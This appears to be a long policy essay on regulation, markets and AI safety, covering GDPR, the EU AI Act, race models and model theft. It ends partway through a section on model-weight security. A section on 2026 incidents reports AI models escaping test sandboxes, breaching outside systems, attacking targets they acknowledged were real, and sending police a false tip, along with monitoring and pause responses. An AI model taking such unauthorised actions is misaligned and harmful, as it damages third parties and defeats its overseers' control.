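The best-known estimate of a technology law's harm to innovation is much larger. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

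The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers could not easily tell in advance which apps would succeed, because otherwise higher costs would have deterred only the apps that few people wanted. If success were completely unpredictable, halving the number of new apps would eventually halve the number of good ones. Using a model of demand, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would in the long run get 32% less benefit from apps than they would have without the law.

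The weakness is that they had no unaffected apps to compare with, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) offers another explanation for the disappearances. Google was clearing out its store at the time. It had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March, about two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall in its number of apps.

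That is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the missing third. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, because these also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. The 32% estimate is based on new apps, so the objection applies less to it than to the more famous figure. But the decline in new apps began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing.

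Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are shares of developers rather than apps, and they exclude developers who had given up altogether, so they can't confirm the 47%, but they make it hard to believe that the law had no effect.

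### Europe's AI Act so far

Nobody can yet say how the EU's AI Act has affected innovation, because much of it has barely taken effect. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, the EU adopted it in 2024, and the duties on advanced models began in August 2025. European regulators have since delayed some provisions and deleted others, as *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes. Most of the available research therefore measures how people reacted to the proposed law.

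The broadest attempt, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), counts applications to the European Patent Office before and after three EU initiatives. It also separately counts the applications it classes as high quality, which are those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

| Initiative and technology | EU growth, all patents | US growth, all patents | EU growth, "high quality" | US growth, "high quality" |
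|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy technology | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act: core AI | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

EU patenting did not fall in any of the three fields, which counts against the most dramatic claims about European regulation. The AI figures show little beyond that, because they compare 2016–2020 with the single year 2021, and applications filed in 2021 will often describe research that began before the Commission published its proposal. When Tomić and Dragičević compared the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries, its small lead in AI could easily have been due to chance. The quality filter is also questionable, since it measures how international a patent is. Because Europe has many small countries close together, a team from Lyon, Turin and Geneva would pass the filter, but one from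 three American states would not.

Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. The Green Deal came with a €1 trillion investment plan, and the EU paired the AI Act with programmes including €43 billion for computer chips. The GDPR had no such programme, and privacy technology is the one field where the EU fell behind the United States in the full count. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that regulation combined with industrial policy encouraged innovation. The figures are consistent with that, but they are equally consistent with the subsidies helping and the rules doing some harm.

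The EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States. The same study attributes about 2% of the gap to regulation, and far more to divided capital markets, a smaller high-tech sector and lower public research spending. The 2% deserves some scepticism because it comes from a general index of product-market regulation, which is a poor stand-in for privacy or AI law. But the gap grew steadily from 2005 to 2023 and did not widen faster after any of the three initiatives. Venture investment is also lower in Europe. It averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Regulation seems unlikely to be the main reason Europe lags behind.

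*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined share prices around the April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with rapid hiring for AI did better than others, apparently because investors expected experience with EU rules to become an advantage. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) expresses a similar hope, that European startups can grow in a stable home market before foreign rivals adapt. But Stigler's theory would also predict an advantage for firms that already know the regulator, and higher share prices don't show that companies invented more.

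The most direct evidence from developers is a survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. One-third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mainly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% said they had not. Without knowing what the features did, it is impossible to say how many were useful and how many the rules were meant to stop.

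### What public money bought

During the Second World War, the American government's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,000 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicine and other urgent problems. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compared places and technologies that received a lot of this money with those that received less. Patenting grew faster in the well-funded places and technologies after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. High-tech companies and jobs also grew in the well-funded places. American invention as a whole shifted towards the technologies the office had funded.

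The contracts went largely to people who were already good at the work, so some of the later growth might have happened anyway. Comparing places also can't fully show how much the clusters gained by attracting engineers from elsewhere. Still, a difference that lasts a quarter of a century is hard to explain as a brief effect of extra spending. The government chose the problems and paid, while companies and universities did the inventing. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is therefore a much weaker objection here than it would be if officials had designed equipment such as radar sets themselves.

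Small grants allow a cleaner comparison, because the US Department of Energy ranks the small companies that apply for research grants and funds as many from the top of the list as its budget allows. Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compares companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased patenting and revenue. Companies that were short of money benefited most, apparently because the grant let them build a prototype. Later grants of about $1 million did much less, so the result supports small early grants but gives little reason to make larger ones.

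China's government has helped its AI companies with data as well as money. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), studied facial-recognition companies with contracts from Chinese police agencies. Training facial-recognition software takes many images of faces, which police agencies with many cameras can supply. The economists compared companies that won contracts from agencies with a lot of surveillance video to companies that won contracts from agencies with little. The companies with access to more video went on to produce substantially more software, both for commercial customers and for the state. Because both groups had government contracts, the difference is unlikely to come only from the income or prestige of working for the police.

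This is the closest of these studies to modern AI, and it is a clear case of state direction increasing commercial innovation. But it covers only one industry, where the state happened to own the scarce input. Chinese industrial policy looks less successful in shipbuilding, an industry the government set out in the 2000s to make the largest in the world. In *China's Industrial Policy* (2019), Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found that government support greatly increased investment and China's market share, but also left the industry fragmented, with many idle shipyards. Subsidies for opening new shipyards were largely wasted. The $184 billion that Chinese guidance funds have put into AI firms could increase innovation or be largely wasted, and the amount alone is not evidence of either.

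### Opening Bell's patents

Some interventions are meant to make a market more open. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, owned Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor in 1947. In 1956 AT&T settled a government antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications and to license its patents, including nearly 8,000 existing ones free of charge.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. A new patent normally cites the earlier patents it builds on, so the economists compared citations to Bell's patents with citations to similar patents that other companies owned. In the first five years after the settlement, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the others, and young and small companies accounted for much of the increase.

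The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telephone network and made its own equipment, so a newcomer with free access to a Bell patent had almost nobody to sell a telephone device to. Until 1968, federal rules barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to the network. The Carterfone decision that year let them connect any lawful device that did no harm, and independent modems and answering machines followed (Stout and Fruits, 2025, *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*). The barrier was partly a private monopoly and partly the regulation that protected it, and the regulator had to act to remove it.

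Stout and Fruits generally favour light regulation, and they warn against treating the 1956 settlement as a model. Their worry is reasonable, because although taking patents on existing inventions can't discourage the work that produced them, companies that expect to lose their next patents may invest less. Watzinger and colleagues studied a single event that nobody had much chance to plan around, and a government that took patents regularly might get a different result.

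### The internet, from public project to private business

Both sides of the argument cite the internet as evidence. The US Defense Department funded its forerunner, ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. The National Science Foundation, another federal agency, funded the network that became the internet's backbone in the late 1980s and restricted commercial traffic on it. In 1995 the foundation shut that network down and private companies took over.

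Two years later, the Clinton administration set out its policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead". It said governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions and, where they had to act, keep their rules minimal, predictable and simple. Online business then grew enormously, and supporters of light rules for AI often cite the framework as proof that the approach works.

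The internet's growth is limited evidence that lighter rules lead to more innovation. The web was already growing very fast by 1997, and there was no internet under strict rules to compare it with. Private companies were also building on about 25 years of publicly funded research. The legal regime was not purely hands-off, either. Stout and Fruits give much of the credit to Section 230, a 1996 provision which says that websites are not liable as publishers for what their users post. This made it far cheaper to start a website. But Section 230 was a special rule that exempted one industry from part of the general law, while supporters of minimal state intervention usually want to rely on general law.

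Public money paid for the early work while there was no market for it, and the government stepped back once companies could make money. This sequence fits the history better than either side's account does, but it is no guide to when a government should step back from a technology that might be dangerous.

### Harms avoided and the direction of invention

Nearly all of these studies count patents, apps or software, so every new product counts as a gain. A torch app that secretly copies its users' contact lists adds one to the total when it appears, and if the GDPR drives it out of the store, its removal counts as a loss. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the law, though partly because they had already been improving. They present their estimate as a loss for policymakers to weigh against the law's benefits, which they did not try to measure in full, so the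 32% is not the net effect of the GDPR.

Patent counts also don't show what kinds of things people are inventing. Aghion and colleagues found that the French rules discouraged most kinds of patent but not those for labour-saving automation, which lets a company produce more without hiring a fiftieth employee. Whether that is good depends on one's view of automation. In climate technology, governments often want to change what people invent more than how much they invent. A carbon tax that led to fewer engine patents and more battery patents would be working as intended even if the total stayed the same.

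In a related paper, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The companies that supplied it also became more innovative. Measured by the amount of software produced, this is a success for industrial policy, but someone who cares about the freedom to protest will want less of this kind of innovation.

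Patents are an especially poor measure of innovation in advanced AI. A company can keep a better training method secret or publish it without applying for a patent. A developer that delays a model to fix a serious flaw also appears less innovative than one that releases its model immediately.

### From small firms to frontier developers

These studies don't support a general rule that either less or more government leads to more innovation, but they do support some narrower claims. Rules that impose fixed costs on many small firms reduce the number of new products, with effects ranging from modest to large. Public money can start work that private investors would not have funded, especially when the government buys something specific or makes small early grants. Opening up a dominant company's technology helps newcomers who can reach customers without that company's permission.

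The handful of companies that develop frontier AI have billions of dollars and can afford to publish a safety framework. A developer also seems very unlikely to hold its yearly revenue just below $500 million to avoid the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois. A smaller developer might keep a training run just below the 10^26 operations at which those laws start to apply, much as French firms stayed at 49 employees to avoid rules that applied at 50, but only if complying would cost more than a better model was worth to it.

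The GDPR evidence is much more relevant to the thousands of companies that build products on top of frontier models than to the frontier developers themselves. These companies resemble app developers in that they have little money and no reliable way to tell which product will succeed. A broad law on how businesses may use AI could therefore reduce innovation more than a stricter law aimed at five or six frontier developers. The number of companies a bill regulates would be a better first check on its likely effect on innovation than the bill's length.

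Public grants matter less at the frontier for the same reason. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150,000, the size of an early energy grant, on capital every six seconds. A government that wanted to affect AI research would get more for its money by paying for work the companies have little reason to fund, or by supporting university researchers and startups that can't afford the computing. The wartime contracts are a closer precedent for this than the energy grants, because the government was buying things that had no ordinary market at the time.

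The Bell settlement is an imperfect model for breaking the leading companies' hold on AI because model weights, unlike patented inventions, are secret. A patent already publishes the invention, so free licensing only removes a legal barrier to using it. Forcing a company to share its weights would give the model's dangerous abilities to everyone who received a copy. Access through the company's servers would be safer, but the company would then control a newcomer's route to customers, much as AT&T did with telephone equipment.

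Averages are also less useful when there are so few companies. Aghion and colleagues could estimate a 5.7% loss because they studied more than 180,000 firms, and one firm's odd decision made no difference. With half a dozen frontier developers, one company's choice to leave a market or cancel a model could outweigh everything the others did. None of these studies examined a rule that makes developers wait for permission before releasing a new model. The main drawback of such a rule would be delay, and the main benefit would be prevented disasters, which counts of patents or apps would not include.

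## Where do competing companies provide too little safety and security?

Companies spend a good deal on preventing some disasters, even though a prevented disaster doesn't appear in their accounts. An airline loses its own planes in a crash, so it has strong reasons to be careful even without a regulator. Supporters of minimal state intervention need to know when such reasons are too weak. Economists and philosophers have described four situations where they may be: when one firm's security depends on another's, when a firm could do more damage than it can pay for, when firms race to be first, and when one firm dominates the market.

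Defenders of markets usually give three replies. The first is that people can write contracts, and the second is that careless firms lose their reputation and then their customers. The third comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people who suffer from a harm can bargain with whoever causes it, and will reach an efficient result if bargaining is easy enough.

### Two companies with a shared weak point

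*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) starts with the example of airline luggage. An airline that scans every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that scans nothing. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it passed through the airports in Frankfurt and London.

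Two companies with connected computers have the same problem. Suppose a breach would cost either company 100. An unprotected company has a 0.2 chance of a breach that starts in its own systems, and protection removes that chance. If its partner is unprotected, the company also has a 0.1 chance of a breach that spreads from the partner, which its own protection doesn't prevent. A second breach adds no further damage.

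A company without protection therefore expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 if its partner is protected. If the partner is also unprotected, the company expects to lose another 0.1 × 100 = 10, but only in the 80% of cases where it has not already had a breach of its own, so its total expected loss is 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 28. A protected company pays for its protection and expects to lose 10 if its partner is unprotected.

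| Expected cost to one company | Protection costs 19 | Protection costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both protect | 19 | 25 |
| It protects, its partner doesn't | 29 | 35 |
| Its partner protects, it doesn't | 20 | 20 |
| Neither protects | 28 | 28 |

When protection costs 19, each company does best by matching its partner. If the partner protects, the company's total cost is 19 with protection and 20 without, so it protects. If the partner doesn't, the total is 29 with protection and 28 without, so it doesn't protect. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore stable outcomes, but the second costs each company 9 more. To move from the second outcome to the first, each company needs only enough confidence that the other will protect too.

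When protection costs 25, a company stays unprotected even if it is confident that its partner will protect. If the partner protects, the company pays 25 with protection and 20 without it. If the partner doesn't, the company pays 35 with protection and 28 without it. Both companies therefore stay unprotected and pay 28 each, when they could have paid 25 each by both protecting.

A compulsory security standard gets both companies to the better outcome at either price. At a price of 19, the standard hardly needs enforcing, because neither company wants to stop protecting once the other has started. At 25, each could save 5 by quietly dropping its protection, so somebody has to inspect them.

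The government can instead subsidize protection. A company will protect itself whatever its partner does if protection costs it less than 18. If the price is 19, the government need only pay one company slightly more than 1, because the other then faces a cost of 19 with protection and 20 without it. If the price is 25, both companies need a subsidy of more than 7. Fining unprotected companies the same amount has the same effect without the public expense.

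One advantage of liability is that officials don't need to know what protection costs. If each company must pay for the losses it passes on, an unprotected company expects to pay 20 for its own breaches and another 8 or 10 for the losses it causes its partner. Protection costs less, at 25, so both companies buy it. But it is difficult to prove where a breach began. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Lockerbie bag.

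The argument that companies can solve this problem without government is strong here, at least for two companies. When protection costs 25, they save 6 between them if both protect, so each has reason to sign a contract that promises protection and lets the other check. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could do the same for a whole industry. The airlines' association, for example, could require its members to screen luggage and to refuse bags from any airline that doesn't.

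Contracts get harder to arrange as the number of companies grows. Where one infected computer can infect all the others, the most that a company will pay for protection when its partners are unprotected falls from 18 with one partner to about 13 with four and below 8 with nine. For airlines it stays near 18, because a bomb can explode only once. Outsiders also struggle to see whether a company has this kind of protection, and a contract between two companies does nothing for a third party who gets hurt. AI developers can write demands into their contracts with the cloud providers, contractors and outside testers they depend on, but they have no contract with a stranger whose server their model attacks.

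### Damage beyond what a company owns

A stranger harmed by a company can sue, but can't collect more than the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) concluded that people who can't pay for all the damage they might cause will take too little care and take up too many dangerous activities. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, since nobody can collect the rest. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because others would bear most of the loss.

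A developer's limited wealth can weaken its incentive to take precautions more under strict liability than under negligence. Imagine an AI developer worth $50 billion whose new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Suppose a $400 million precaution would halve the danger, reducing the expected damage by $5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever its model causes harm, so the precaution saves it only $250 million and it doesn't take it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing. If the precaution counts as proper care, it saves the developer the full $500 million, so the developer takes it.

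So negligence law, which already covers most AI harm in the United States, handles this problem better than strict liability. But courts must be able to determine what proper care for a frontier model is, and they have little settled practice to go on. Negligence law also gives a developer who takes proper care no reason to consider whether the model is worth building despite the remaining danger.

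Shavell found a flaw in each possible remedy. Safety regulation acts before the harm, but it is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining danger. The law can make a parent company or shareholders pay, which helps if they have money and some control. It can threaten managers with prison, but imprisonment is costly to impose. Compulsory insurance has its own complications. The law can also require a minimum amount of capital, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that should be allowed in. For example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage in a rare accident, while its expected damage is only $100,000. An owner who could easily pay the $100,000 would fail a $2 million capital requirement. In AI, such a rule would favor established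 companies, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

The severity of the problem varies greatly among AI developers. A developer with just over $500 million in yearly revenue might well be unable to pay for the kind of billion-dollar catastrophe the three American state laws address. By contrast, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so its owners have a great deal to lose from anything short of a national disaster.

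That valuation is also the best argument for reputation as a safeguard. Most of it consists of profits that investors hope for, and a scandal could destroy those even if no court awarded damages. Reputation therefore puts more at risk than liability alone, but the loss is still limited because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Contracts help customers, who can ask for a guarantee or a deposit, but not people who have no dealings with the company. Coase's bargain, in which the people at risk pay the developer to be careful, fails most clearly, because the possible victims of an engineered pandemic include nearly everyone alive and each of them would rather somebody else paid.

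### Racing to be first

Even a company that could pay for any accident might cut corners to beat a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

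Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its caution, *s*, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × *s*. But the half of the time it would have won anyway, its win is now one point more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Caution falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For *n* teams, *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

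Armstrong and colleagues also solved two other cases, in which each team knows its own ability or everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

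More teams and more enmity between them make the outcome less safe throughout the table. Extra teams can help in one case the table omits, where ability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own ability. Surprisingly, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses once, there is a single prize, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. Caution always slows a team down, although in practice an AI system that behaves reliably is easier to sell. Much of the result also depends on enmity between teams, which nobody has measured. Armstrong and colleagues mention some possible refinements, such as vaguer information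 and a race that unfolds over time.

Modeling the race over time makes a large difference. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up with no government involved. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, as with the two companies facing a price of 19.

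Here, unlike in the 2013 result, knowing about a rival's progress supports restraint. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint becomes harder to keep up, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The difference seems to come from the chance to respond. In a single round, knowing that a rival is close only makes a team hurry, but over many rounds it also lets each firm see that the other is still holding back. AI companies release models every few months, so the assumption of many rounds looks more realistic.

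There is also a little evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game are in a very different position from a company's board, but if companies behave similarly, the leader's good intentions are weak evidence of how safely the companies behind it will act.

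Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of this effect for the period between AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He estimates that three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all face the same limit on how much of their computing goes into research, set to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing for safety, without otherwise slowing down, only lowers the chance to 54%.

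The 75% is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also doesn't measure how strong the rivalry is. He assumes that racing companies put half of their computing into research, then calculates how strong the rivalry must be to explain that. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of rivalry can explain that share. His qualitative finding is probably more useful. One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, since its rivals slow only part of the way.

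Defenders of the market can reply that the companies could agree among themselves to provide more safety. The companies are few, they know each other, and a catastrophe would ruin them too, so a Coasean bargain looks feasible. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed a letter on the subject, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools, which suggests that they doubted a private deal would be enough.

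They had good reasons for doubt. Each company would have to show its rivals that it wasn't secretly training a bigger model. Antitrust law also normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies may need the state's permission to do so. Even a perfect agreement would reflect only the companies' own losses. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, harm to everyone else is given no weight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, leaves out the hardest part. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed.

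### One company or many?

Even if rivalry between companies makes AI less safe, a monopoly might not be safer. Economists usually criticize monopolies for charging too much and letting quality slip because customers can't leave. Safety is part of a product's quality, so a monopolist might neglect it.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI tends towards monopoly. A model, like a railway, is very expensive to build and cheap to use, so one company can serve everybody at a lower cost than two. A company with a popular model also collects more data from its users, which makes the model better and more popular still. They want the government to act early, for instance by regulating prices and products, financing competitors or building a public alternative.

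Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to each step of the natural monopoly argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*'s online journal. They argue that the cost of training should be judged relative to the size of the market. They put that cost at perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also halves about every eight months, so rivals can catch up cheaply, and their main example is DeepSeek. Conversations with ordinary users now matter much less as training data, because companies improve models mostly by having them practise on difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The price of OpenAI's best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of text) during 2025.

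The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, takes the same side. Its Truth on the Market post *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral and xAI as active rivals and notes that the most visible leader in consumer AI is not one of the old technology giants. It objects to regulators presuming that partnerships between large companies and startups are harmful, since these deals may give startups the money and computing power they need to compete.

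So far, the replies have the stronger case on the market for models, but they are weaker on the chips and cloud computing that models depend on. Goldstein and Salib leave both out of their argument and agree that those markets look more concentrated. Entering the frontier has also become more expensive than their figures suggest. A billion dollars is about half of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on capital each day in 2026, and a newcomer has to compete with them for the same chips.

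Even if this argument is correct, it doesn't settle the question of safety, and may make it harder. The less it costs to catch up, the less time a careful leader gains by holding back a dangerous model, because a follower will have something similar in about six months. A follower that spent $5 million on training may also have little to lose in court. Strong competition between cheap, capable models therefore keeps prices low and gives customers a choice, but it worsens both the race and the judgment-proof problem. Goldstein and Salib think governments should leave market power alone for now but regulate the danger that AI will help terrorists or escape control.

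### What AI agents did in 2026

Until 2026 nearly all of this was theory. That summer, several companies found that their models had broken into other people's computers.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test and had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases where Claude had reached the open internet, according to Fortune (2026). In early August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's cases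 also involved a misconfigured test environment run by another firm, and that Britain's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, so such incidents can happen even when a government office is involved.

The badly configured tests are close to textbook cases of interdependent security, because the developer's own precautions were not enough when a partner's failed. The developer could have written stricter terms into the testing contract here, and presumably will next time, but the companies whose systems the models attacked had no contract through which to demand better precautions.

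Anthropic described its incidents as misaligned but narrow. Claude kept to the exercises it had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what it had done, which is somewhat reassuring. Another result is less reassuring. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

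We can learn more about detection from a smaller incident. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude used its form to submit a false tip. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for the delay. According to Anthropic's own account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or enter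 personal data, but did not forbid filling in forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

The police filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent a day on it. Liability would have done nothing because the harm was trivial and nobody sues over a spam message. Even if AI agents sent a million of them to a million different offices, nobody might still sue. Shavell's theory concerns harms too large for the company responsible to pay for. The 2026 incidents don't test it, because any of these companies could easily have paid for the damage.

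In August, OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under the new procedures, an automated monitor should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune (2026). This process relies partly on reading the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged isn't always an accurate record of why it acts. Anthropic also paused some training.

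These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model. Two leading rivals gave up time during intense competition, though no law required it. The pauses fit Fudenberg and Koh's account better, in which a leader stops when it gets too far ahead of safety research. Reputation explains them about as well, because OpenAI had just embarrassed itself in front of customers worried about hackers. Reputation also worked between companies, as one company's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, which is more than any regulator had achieved.

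The same facts also give supporters of self-regulation reason to worry. Anthropic made that search after a rival's public embarrassment, not as a matter of routine. A company's reputation suffers only for what people find out, and the public knows about these incidents because the companies chose to reveal them. A company that searched less thoroughly or kept quiet would have had a better reputation. The pauses were also short and partial, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Two weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the four extra years in Gan's example, and nothing here shows what a company would do if caution meant permanently losing its lead.

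On this evidence, the case for leaving safety to companies is strongest when the victim is a customer or business partner and the damage is visible and small enough for the company to pay for. It is weakest when the victims have no dealings with the company, the failure is hidden, or the damage is more than any company could pay for. Requiring companies to report incidents quickly would expose hidden failures without burdening companies much. It would also make reputation a better check on companies, which even people who trust markets have reason to want. It would help much less when companies are racing each other, because they may already know the danger and still be afraid to stop alone.

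## Who should protect AI models from theft?

AI companies have their own reason to prevent theft, which gives supporters of minimal state intervention a strong starting argument. A company may never pay for the damage its model does to others, but it loses directly when the model is stolen. Banks and jewellers guard their property without the government telling them how, and a frontier model's weights are worth far more than a jeweller's stock. But the theft may harm others much more than it harms the company, and the thief may be a foreign intelligence service that no company can keep out alone.

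### What a thief gets

Discussions of AI model theft usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and its developers also needed data and years of research. A thief with the weights can skip all of that. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens at the time. The thief might also be able to work out the model's design from the weights.

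OpenAI or Anthropic can refuse a dangerous request, close an account or withdraw a model, but neither can also control a stolen copy on somebody else's computers. A criminal group could use it to break into hospitals. A rival state could use it for espionage or weapons research, or to help build its own next model. The company might not even lose any customers, because an intelligence service that uses a copy in secret wouldn't be competing for them.

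A stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage as other models catch up. On 70 narrow hacking tasks run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best. On these figures, protecting a model's weights would delay a thief's access to similar capabilities by months rather than years. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict future gaps, and a few months could matter a great deal if the stolen model can do AI research by itself.

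### RAND's five security levels

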